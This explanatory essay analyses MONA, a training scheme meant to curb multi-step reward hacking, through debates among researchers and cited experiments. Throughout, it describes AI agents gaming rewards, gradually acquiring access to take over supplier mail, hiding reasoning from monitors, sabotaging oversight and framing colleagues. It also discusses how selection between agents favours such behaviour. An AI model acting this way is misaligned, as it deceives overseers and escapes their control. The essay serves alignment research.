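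Ngo supported this with a formal equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's score for action a in state s. Ordinary RL has the same best policy if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ any action available there. In the purchasing example, M includes the delay and is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. The best scores in step 2 are 1.0 after A and 1.6 after B. With γ = 1, the rewards for step 1 become −0.1 for A and −1.1 for B, and adding the rewards for step 2 gives returns of 0.9 and 0.5. Ordinary RL now chooses A as well.

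The equivalence is correct, but the two methods aren't equally easy to use. To calculate the reward of −1.1 for B, the firm has to know that B will lead to a score of 1.6 in step 2. MONA leads to the same choice when the manager knows nothing about the inflated savings. Ngo's objection is stronger when the manager foresees them.

Ngo's main example is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. The imagined propaganda might persuade the overseer, or the overseer might see that the book will sell. The overseer then gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score, which reinforces the planning that produced it.

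An overseer who can't predict the later paragraphs of an argument in detail can't be influenced by them. But Ngo replied that such an overseer also can't reward good plans that depend on details. To approve of the right nuts and bolts for a rocket, an overseer has to predict months in advance what the rocket will need. Ngo thought it unlikely that an overseer could predict well enough to train an AI to build rockets but not well enough to be persuaded by an argument they only imagined.

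Rohin Shah replied that people often judge actions without predicting their results. Most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and few work out the consequences first. An overseer could likewise disapprove of a boat that circles for points instead of racing, regardless of the score the overseer expects. Shah argued that small errors in an outcome reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to. He also expected overseers with AI assistance to be more capable than the agents they train. Ngo answered that an overseer who could notice bad behavior in time to disapprove of it could also penalize it under ordinary RL.

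Much of this disagreement depends on whether the overseer's errors are related. Suppose a scheme needs five set-up steps, and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly favoring each one. The overseer will favor all five in one case out of 100,000 if the errors are independent, but in one case out of ten if they all come from a single mistaken belief about the final result. Another participant in the discussion thought dangerous plans were unlikely because they need many separate approvals. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't separate when the overseer bases them all on the same expected result.

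In Filan's interview, Lindner accepted that a policy with the best possible score might still carry out a long-term hack, but he said training was unlikely to find such a policy. Ngo's novelist already has a long-term plan, he said, whereas MONA changes a policy gradually and favors only changes that raise the score for the current step. Filan doubted that this was enough. In his chemical example, the overseer foresees feeling pleasantly woozy and giving a thumbs-up, and so approves of each slightly more intoxicating mixture. Training then pushes the agent towards the hack at each step, even though the agent has no plan to reach it.

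Lindner didn't dispute the logic of that story and said the question was how often such cases occur. Filan also imagined an AI that sets up a new corporate structure. The overseer correctly expects large profits but doesn't notice the shady dealings that will produce them. This scenario seems more likely in practice than the chemical example.

### Access that looks useful

Lindner's reply relies on the first steps of a hack looking strange, as a sudden request for all the supplier mail would. Requests for broader access or more responsibility often look sensible. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for control a little at a time, and the manager would give 0.9 to simply placing each order without asking for anything:

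| The agent asks to | Benefit the manager expects | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier mail | Staff answer fewer questions | 0.95 |
| Draft replies for staff to send | Suppliers get faster answers | 0.95 |
| Send routine replies itself | Staff no longer check every message | 0.93 |
| Receive all supplier mail first | Nobody handles a message twice | 0.92 |

MONA reinforces all four requests, although the manager gave the whole takeover only 0.6 when the agent asked for it at once. The final request now seems like a formality because staff hardly deal with the mail anymore. The manager may forecast every benefit accurately and still be wrong to judge each new permission without considering what the agent could do with all of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the path to a multi-step hack may also look best to people at every step.

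MONA still reduces the reward for gaining access. If the last request leads to savings of 1.6 instead of 1.0, ordinary RL reinforces it whenever the manager's approval is above 0.3, because the extra savings make up for an approval score up to 0.6 lower. MONA reinforces it only when approval is above 0.9. The agent therefore gets as much access as the manager considers useful, but it receives no extra reward for what it can do with that access later.

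The firm could reduce this further by subtracting 0.1 from the score of any request for a new permission. The highest total in the table would then be 0.85, below the 0.9 for placing the order. But the penalty would also discourage the agent from requesting access it needs. Permissions that expire after each order would be more precise, since the agent could do its work without keeping control for the next order. The manager would also have to see the full list of current permissions when scoring a new request.

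### Goals learned in other training

MONA changes what training rewards, but an agent may already tend to seek influence. Filan distinguished bad behavior that training rewards from bad behavior that a model tends towards anyway, and Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses the first kind. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model whose developers gave it a "character" might pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged. An agent could also reason about how it is built and take a single action that commits its later selves to its goals. For example, the purchasing agent might leave itself a standing instruction to keep suppliers away from the manager.

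Models can develop such tendencies from reading alone. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. They gave four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, hard programming problems with three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem, such as exiting before the tests ran.

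In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and research papers, that described the loopholes. After the RL training, the team ran six tests for misaligned behavior. These are the results for two of the models, with two runs each in the document version:

| Model and version | Average misalignment over six tests | Rate in the test about framing a colleague |
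|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, loopholes in the prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, loopholes in the prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, loopholes in documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B, loopholes in documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

The effect varied across tests and models. In the worst run, the test about framing a colleague accounted for nearly 11 of the 12.8 percentage points. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when the team trained it on the same problems with the loopholes closed, so the contribution of reward hacking is clearer for Olmo 32B. The two other models, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series, didn't learn to use the loopholes from the documents.

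But training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model before any RL. MONA can't prevent this increase by removing a reward, because no reward caused it. Golechha and colleagues note that Anthropic's study found no such effect from documents alone, so the effect may depend on the model or the documents.

The spread of reward hacking also matters because MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Each of the three loopholes fits into a single submission, so training with a one-step horizon could still reinforce it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives further evidence that such hacks can affect behavior towards overseers. In its experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini sabotaged oversight more often after learning to hack coding tasks, while a comparison model did so less often. Williams and colleagues likewise found that harmful behavior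 often carried over from one of their chatbot tasks to another. An agent trained with MONA could therefore learn to cheat within a step and become more inclined to seek influence over several steps, though the MONA experiments didn't test for this.

Training for good long-term scores may also encourage long-term goals. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on AIs that might fake good behavior during training to gain power later, Carlsmith argues that even short episodes can encourage such goals if their purpose is to produce long-term optimization. MONA fits that description, since the overseer rewards actions for helping the rest of the task. An agent that cares about the task's eventual success could earn the same scores as one that cares only about approval. The coding experiments don't test this possibility directly.

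MONA can weaken a bad tendency when it shows up in training and the overseer scores it below the alternative. In Camera Dropbox, MONA removed a hack that the agent already used every time. But a tendency that appears only in situations outside training never gets a low score.

### Choosing models by their results

Companies also favor influence when they choose between agents. Suppose a firm trains ten purchasing agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest recorded savings. If each agent has a 5% chance of having learned to take over the mail by accident, the chance that at least one has done so is

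1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

That agent's total for savings and delay is 1.5, compared with 1.0 for an honest one, so the firm probably chooses it. With 50 agents, the chance is 92%. MONA gave no agent credit for the extra savings, but the firm favored them by choosing between agents on this total. Developers routinely choose this way. Williams and colleagues tested the highest-reward version of each chatbot because developers would choose it in practice.

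Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data or situations it will face later. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by making its users more predictable. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learning method doesn't lead the system to pursue it, and changing the method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

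Their simplest test for agents is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Despite its name, it therefore corresponds to the purchasing agent's takeover of the mail. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A shortsighted agent should still defect, because defecting always earns more in the current round. Agents trained by a simple policy-gradient method with a discount factor of 0 almost always defected.

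The team then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned with a discount factor of 0, but many populations learned to cooperate. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more likely. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, which is then copied because it earns high rewards.

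This happened even when the program compared agents on a single round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have the higher reward. The selection program can therefore produce this result without adding up rewards over time, as long as the agents it compares benefit from their own earlier behavior.

Q-learning sometimes had the same problem without any selection. Its reward estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating if the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous move. But an agent that keeps making the same move mostly gets rewards of −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, which makes cooperating look better. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that could observe its previous move, unlike this one, would find that defecting earns more after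 either move, so this failure is most relevant to agents that don't know how their earlier actions affected their situation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles became less likely to return. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. Less accurate recommenders caused less change with population-based training than without it, so tests on one of those might have missed the problem.

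As a remedy, the team tried context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to the agent that takes its place. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without selection in most cases, although small populations with replacement after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation.

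The purchasing firm could rotate its ten agents between departments after each order. An agent that took over one department's mail would then raise the recorded savings of the next agent there, which would make it harder for the firm to favor the takeover when comparing agents. But if customers compare whole products, and all ten agents are copies of the same model, the takeover still improves that model's chances of being chosen. Selecting by audited savings would address the false figures in either case.

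Choosing one agent from ten shapes behavior much less than millions of training updates do, and it can favor only behavior that at least one of them already shows. Repeating the choice strengthens its effect. If a firm copies the winner, varies the copies' training and chooses again each quarter, it is running a slow form of population-based training. MONA's short horizon applies to the updates within each quarter but not to the choice at the quarter's end.

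The following table considers each measure by itself. Outcome-free approval means scoring without information about actual results.

| Route to influence | Myopia | Decoupling | Outcome-free approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading proposal persuades the overseer | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| An action changes its own score | Untouched | Removed if all scores change equally, otherwise sometimes reduced | Removed only if the program reads the score before the action |
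| The overseer foresees a good result but not the bad way it comes about | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced, since forecasts can still include the hack |
| The overseer grants access that looks useful | Reduced, since later misuse earns no credit | Untouched | Reduced, since inflated results can't make access look better |
| The agent learned to seek influence elsewhere | Reduced only where training lowers the score for doing so | Untouched | Reduced only where the overseer marks it down |
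| The company chooses agents by their results | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched unless the company also chooses without outcomes |

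## What the schemes cost in capability

An agent that gets no credit for later rewards will miss some strategies that would have worked. How many it misses depends mostly on how well the overseer can foresee the later benefits of an action when deciding whether to approve it.

### What approval can replace

In theory, MONA need not cost anything. Suppose the approval equals γE[v\*(s′)], where v\*(s′) is the return that an optimal agent would get from the next state onwards. The MONA agent then picks the action a that maximizes

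r(s, a) + γE[v\*(s′)]

This is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. A policy that maximizes this return in every state is optimal, by a standard result in RL. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as proof that MONA can find the best policy for any task.

The proof assumes that training finds the best-scoring action in every state. It also assumes an overseer who knows how well an optimal agent would do from any state, which in Go would mean knowing perfect play. "Optimal" here means earning the most measured reward, so this overseer would also approve of reward hacks.

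A second theorem asks less of the overseer. Let V(s) be the return that an expert, such as the purchasing manager, would get from state s, and let the approval be γE[V(s′)]. The MONA agent now maximizes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

which is the return if the agent takes a and the expert does the rest. The expert's own action gives Q = V(s), so the agent's action gives at least V(s). The same holds at the next state, and at every state after that. Leaving out the averages,

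V(s₁) ≤ r₁ + γV(s₂) ≤ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₃) ≤ …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the agent's rewards. The chain ends with the agent's own return, which is therefore at least as high as the expert's. Perfect imitation of the expert would only equal it.

The theorem doesn't say how large the improvement is. Suppose the manager normally places orders as asked, and the agent has three other options:

| Action in step 1 | Recorded return if the manager finishes | Recorded return if the agent finishes |
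|---|---|---|
| Place the order as asked | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect three quotes first | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Start an online auction among suppliers | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Route supplier messages through itself | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With approval based on the manager's own returns, the MONA agent chooses the quotes and beats the manager by 0.2. It misses the auction, an honest strategy worth 2.0, because the manager has never run one and would do it badly. It also rejects taking over the mail, because the manager wouldn't complete the hack. A manager who merely understood why auctions lower prices could approve of the agent running one, and much of the loss would disappear.

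Errors in the approval weaken the guarantee. If each score is off by at most ε, the agent may choose an action up to 2ε worse than the expert's, and over T steps its return may fall short by up to 2εT. In a game of 50 moves like Camera Dropbox, errors of 0.01 could produce a shortfall of up to 1.0, the value of one box. Random errors usually do less damage because they don't all favor the worst action.

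The scores don't have to be exact if they rank the actions correctly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* states that training on step scores preserves the best final outcome only if no inferior action gets the highest score or ties for it. According to the paper, a score based only on the latest event can break this condition by ignoring earlier evidence. A manager who sees today's cheap offer but not last month's failed delivery would rank the suppliers wrongly.

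### Move 37 and an experiment with Go

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts. They think MONA would have had difficulty producing the move, and perhaps never could have, because it relied on foresight that surprised people.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is a clear case. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and when he returned he thought hard about it rather than treating it as a blunder. The commentators found it unusual but soon seemed to understand some of the idea behind it. Filan suspects that a top professional of the time might have rated the position highly, although a strong amateur would not. He accepts that nobody saw why it was the best move. That matters because MONA reinforces a move only if the overseer scores it above the alternatives, and judging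 that a move is probably not a blunder gives the overseer little reason to do so.

Filan finds better examples in the opening, where AI programs overturned a good deal of human theory. Some of their moves look bad until about ten more are played out, in a game of around 200 moves. A ten-step horizon might let an agent learn many of these moves, because the overseer would judge the position after the ten moves rather than the opening move itself.

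Filan proposed an experiment to measure how much capability is lost with MONA. The value function of a Go program that plays like a 5-dan amateur, a good player but far below professionals, would serve as the approval for training a new program with MONA. The experiment would then measure how far the new program surpasses the amateur level. Lindner called this a great proposal and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, though Filan expected it to need a lot of computing power. The experiment had not been run when they spoke in 2025.

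Go suits the purpose because its reward is sound, so every lost game would be a real loss of capability. However, the improvement theorem applies only if the approval is the amateur's true chance of winning from a position, and an amateur's estimate of that chance can be wrong. The experimenters could measure the chance by letting the amateur program finish many games from the position. This would make the approval depend on outcomes, but that would be harmless in Go because a program can't fake a win.

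### Is judging easier than inventing?

Lindner expects MONA to reach a significantly superhuman level in some work, such as automating alignment research, because people can recognize good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. When he advises students, he often reads research proposals that he considers excellent but would never have thought of. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and one trained on the approval of better researchers might improve further. He doesn't claim that MONA would match the capability achievable with well-specified outcome rewards.

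The MONA experiments offer slight support for the idea that an agent trained on an overseer's approval can outperform the overseer. A reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked why developers shouldn't let the overseer choose the actions, and one of the MONA researchers replied that the trained agents had outperformed their starting point. In the loan task, the agent and the overseer had started as the same model, but the agent also learned from the loan labels, which the overseer didn't supply. In the coding task, the prompt made the agent a bad programmer but didn't affect the overseer, so the overseer started out stronger.

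Byrnes expects the loss of capability to be "super high" for AI that could transform the economy. In 2023 he thought it might be zero or even negative for existing systems, which weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. He mainly argues that getting things done depends on figuring things out, a process an outsider can hardly follow.

One of his examples is an AI that designs an airplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The agent's reward doesn't depend on how the airplane turns out, so the auditor must not only find the email reasonable but also be able to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar ones that would achieve nothing.

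This is harder than advising students because training compares a huge number of actions and keeps whatever scores best, while Lindner compares a handful of proposals from people who want their research to succeed. Suppose the auditor wrongly gives 1% of useless emails the same score as the useful one. Among a thousand candidates, about ten useless emails would then tie with the useful one, so training wouldn't favor it.

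An AI overseer could reduce this problem by reading the agent's complete log, which a busy manager wouldn't have time to do. The log still won't contain the intuitions that the agent acquired in training. The agent could explain them, but it could also use its explanations to mislead the overseer.

Byrnes also expects such an AI to be bad at taking actions to gain information. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to buy samples from three unknown suppliers. Ordinary RL reinforces this if later orders go better, whereas MONA reinforces it only if the manager understands in advance why the samples would be useful. The agent can still read the test results and act on them, since MONA limits what training rewards, not what the agent observes. People also approve experiments without knowing how they will turn out. For AI that automates science, Heath suggests approval modeled on pre-registration,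 in which researchers commit to a study plan before they collect data. Byrnes's objection is strongest when the agent wants to test a hunch it can't explain.

Byrnes gives AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of an action whose reasons people can't follow. He thinks thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce the loss in capability but not eliminate it. He also worries that his objections have good answers he hasn't tried hard enough to find.

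### Real losses and false ones

When MONA earns less than ordinary RL, part of the difference may never have been worth having. The gap in recorded return is the gap in real return plus the gap in false return. In the purchasing example, MONA collects quotes, and ordinary RL might find either the takeover or the auction:

| What ordinary RL finds | Recorded: ordinary RL | Recorded: MONA | Real: ordinary RL | Real: MONA |
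|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over supplier mail | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Running an auction | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

In the firm's accounts, MONA does worse in both cases, by 0.3 and by 0.8. With MONA, the firm is actually 0.3 better off in the first case and 0.8 worse off in the second. The results in DeepMind's language-model environments resemble the first case: MONA earned a lower reward but produced programs that did better on held-out tests and loan decisions that ignored nationality. DeepMind built those environments around a flawed reward, so the results don't show how often the second case occurs.

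Suppose the agent finds a high-scoring strategy that the manager doesn't understand. With probability q it is a real discovery that MONA would miss, worth G more than what MONA finds, and otherwise it is a hack that costs H. Giving up such strategies pays if

q < H / (G + H)

With G = 0.8 and H = 0.3, MONA is the better choice only if fewer than 27% of these strategies are real discoveries. If a hack could cost the firm 8 (H = 8), the threshold rises to 91%. Farquhar and colleagues use the same reasoning, without the formula, to advise against using MONA on current systems, because they considered those systems' potential for harm limited.

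Machine-checked mathematics is at the other extreme. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so an accepted proof is valid even if nobody understands it. If an agent spent days building lemma upon lemma, MONA would lose real discoveries whenever the overseer failed to see where a lemma led, and would prevent few hacks in return. There is more opportunity for hacking if the agent also translates the problem into formal language, because it could write an easier statement in one step and prove it in the next, like the coding agent that wrote trivial tests. The developer also has to protect the checker and the statement from the agent. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, warns that environments where agents run code expose the reward to leaked solutions and manipulated tests.

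### Why reasoning models learned from outcomes

The developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, had to choose between rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek rewarded the answer. The company trained its R1-Zero model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

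DeepSeek tried process reward models and listed three difficulties. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra work. DeepSeek also avoided learned models of the final outcome for the third reason. It suspected, too, that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, which is the argument from move 37 applied to reasoning.

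DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero is evidence against having a model score intermediate reasoning, but it doesn't show that a short horizon reduces capability. R1-Zero answered each problem in one response, and nothing in the environment interrupted it, however long the response was. MONA treats the whole response as a single step, so training R1-Zero with MONA would work the same way, with correctness as the instantaneous reward.

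MONA would face a risk of reward hacking on longer tasks, where a learned overseer has to supply the approval. DeepSeek faced the same risk when it trained R1 to be helpful in general conversation. It had no rules to check the answers, so it used learned reward models. It confined these preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

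Trained judges have since become more useful. A final answer doesn't show whether a proof is sound, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) DeepSeek trained a language model, the verifier, to find faults in proofs and used it to reward a second model, the prover, for writing better ones. A further check, called meta-verification, reduces the number of nonexistent faults that the verifier reports. DeepSeek also uses more computing power on verification to label hard proofs automatically, so that the verifier can improve along with the prover.

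Judges can learn to assess individual steps without step-level labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges trained only on whether solutions were right or wrong. One based on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 also became better at locating the faulty step. Another, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at predicting whether a solution was wrong, but later in training it became worse at finding the error. The paper suggests that weaker models take a shortcut by guessing the verdict. Such a judge would be a poor overseer for MONA, which depends on the score for each step.

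For agents that take many steps, recent methods still mostly base rewards on the outcome. *Intern-S2-Preview* gives every part of a session the same final reward. A separate process check reduces the credit for clear errors in successful sessions, such as malformed or repeated tool calls, but never changes whether the session counts as a success. In the purchasing example, this check would penalize a badly formatted order but not the takeover of the mail.

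Step scores can also improve capability, as the video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* shows. After its developers had phased out the judge's scores, the agent averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 of an agent trained on outcomes alone. On a fourth type, called Fine Cut, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, while the outcome-trained agent improved by 0.050.

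These studies vary the source of the reward but keep the horizon long. Measuring directly how much MONA reduces capability would require training the same agent twice with the same rewards, once crediting each action only with the reward for that step and once with the rewards from the whole task, on tasks where the final reward is reliable.

### The price of approval

Outcome data is often easy to collect. The purchasing firm records its savings anyway, and a computer can check a mathematical answer instantly. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gives this as the reason outcome rewards scale well, although they also reward runs that reach the right result through faulty steps.

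Approving each step takes a person's time. A manager who spends a minute on each step of 48 two-step orders a day needs more than an hour and a half. Training from scratch would take far more. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's training used 10,400 updates of 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. At one minute per solution, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to score them.

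AI overseers are cheaper than human ones, but they can still use more compute than the agent. One reader of the MONA post imagined a computer-using agent whose actions are about ten tokens long, with three models spending 10,000 tokens debating each action, a thousand times as many as the agent uses. One of MONA's authors recommended evaluating steps of about a hundred actions instead, which would lower the ratio to ten. The author also thought that such agents were too weak to need debate and that a person or a single model could judge them.

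A cheap overseer may also teach badly. With approval from simple classifiers, Heath's agent did its task as intended in only 11.9% of games.

MONA saves some computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through long runs. In the interview with Filan, Lindner thought the cost of approval would probably outweigh this saving. He was more interested in MONA's effect on exploration, which could let an agent learn from fewer runs. One-step credit is also less noisy. Suppose the rewards in a 50-step task vary independently and by similar amounts. The total that ordinary RL credits to the first action then has 50 times the variance of a single reward, so the agent needs many more runs to tell a good first action from a bad one. Large random errors in the approval would cancel this advantage.

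### Imitation, quantilization and other cautious methods

Developers could accept a lower return in other ways. The safest is to train the agent only to imitate people, without optimizing. The improvement theorem shows what MONA can add to imitation.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, limits how hard an agent optimizes. The agent starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human manager would take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If managers take over the supplier mail in one order out of 10,000, an agent that picks from the top 10% does so in at most one order out of 1,000, and an agent that picks from the top 1% does so in at most one out of 100. A smaller q brings higher returns and more hacks. MONA could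 prevent the takeovers altogether, but only if the overseer scores them below the alternatives.

Filan guessed that quantilization would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner saw no clear winner in theory, since developers can adjust both methods, and wanted someone to compare them in practice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that quantilization's fraction and starting distribution are hard to choose.

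Filan also described conservative agents, which avoid anything unfamiliar in case it brings a low reward, or leave such decisions to a person. He expected MONA to outperform most of them. Lindner broadly agreed, because conservative agents optimize the same reward less hard without gaining a new source of foresight. He suggested combining the two approaches by treating the measured reward cautiously and adding approval to guide the agent.

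### When the cost is worth paying

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of the time. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, because people could still detect and fix most reward hacking before it did serious harm. They expected this to change as models became more capable, especially if models could copy themselves and spread.

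They make an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Based on their loan experiment, they also warn that developers who use a monitor's verdict as a reward should avoid full-horizon RL unless they can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning.

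One of the MONA authors later repeated in an online discussion that the team wasn't advocating MONA for present use, and according to another comment, the core team had moved on to other work. Lindner was a little more favorable when he spoke to Filan, calling it plausible that MONA would improve performance in the near term, given how developers now design AI systems.

Part of the original reasoning is out of date. One of MONA's authors commented under the 2025 post that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind. A year later, Anthropic was discarding days of training because of reward hacking. Anthropic found those hacks and responded to them, which is the approach the MONA paper recommends trying first. But the case for the exception is now stronger, because more developers train capable agents on rewards they know are flawed.

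Competition makes the loss of capability harder to accept. Byrnes imagines a company that insists on this kind of supervision competing with one that lets its staff build the most powerful AI they can. Customers who can't see false returns will prefer the second company's product even when it is worse. When a reader asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked, one of its authors, who worked at such a company, declined to speculate but said that no leading lab was so competent that its failure to use a method proved the method useless. The author added that MONA often lowers the measured reward, so developers probably don't want it while serious reward hacking is rare.

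Another researcher argued that safety researchers needn't promote MONA, because developers would switch to shorter horizons on their own once long ones caused trouble. The MONA author doubted this and gave the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The author expected developers to fix each failure as it appeared and never notice the common cause. Even if they noticed it, their first attempt at MONA would probably go badly, because they would have no practice in giving approval. The author thought the biggest open question was how to provide approval that makes the model perform well, and didn't think anyone had tried to answer it.
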